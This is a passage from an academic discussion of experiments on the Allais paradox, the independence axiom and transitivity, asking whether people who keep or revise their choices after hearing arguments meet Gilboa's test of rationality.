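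People can also persist in an error. By Gilboa's test, a person who keeps the Allais choices only because they couldn't follow the explanation still counts as rational. People may have stuck with L2 for a similar reason. In the third stage they saw the bets in the same format as before, so they could learn that the principle favoured L1 without working out that L1 had better odds. Showing each person both formats together would be a fairer test. Benjamin and colleagues did something like this for the independence axiom, and Herweg and colleagues report that people who saw two descriptions of the same choice side by side tended to revise their answers in line with the axiom.

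Others may give way too easily. The online participants who changed their choices to fit the opposite of the independence axiom are very unlikely to have discovered that it was right. Humphrey and Kruse told people that the arguments came from economists, which might have pressured them to agree. But if people had simply deferred to economists, both arguments would have been equally effective. Instead, 53 per cent yielded to the argument for the sure-thing principle, while only 36 per cent adopted the Allais pattern after reading the argument for it. In a separate experiment, Kruse found that people were no more likely to switch after reading one argument than after reading both.

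Statistical tests for random error can't settle the matter either. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues find that Allais-type choices reflect a systematic preference that noise cannot explain, but a person might still disown such a preference on reflection, as Savage did.

Comparing principles within one experiment is more informative, because tiredness and deference should affect responses to all of them. In Bonn, people endorsed stochastic dominance twice as often as branch independence and were much more likely to correct themselves after violating it, which suggests a real difference in appeal. But people in Ohio endorsed stochastic dominance more than any other principle and then corrected only 29 per cent of their violations of it, so the difference may depend on how easily people can see that they have violated a principle.

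Gilboa's test also does not specify how much analysis a person has to see. The 30 people in Bonn who kept their circles had seen transitivity applied to three bets, but not the argument that a persistent trader can turn such a circle into a loss. That argument might have changed some of their minds, while others might have said that they would stick to a plan. A defender of transitivity can therefore say that these people had not yet seen the argument that matters, but a regret theorist can say the same about the 11 who removed their circles without hearing Loomes and Sugden's defence of such circles.
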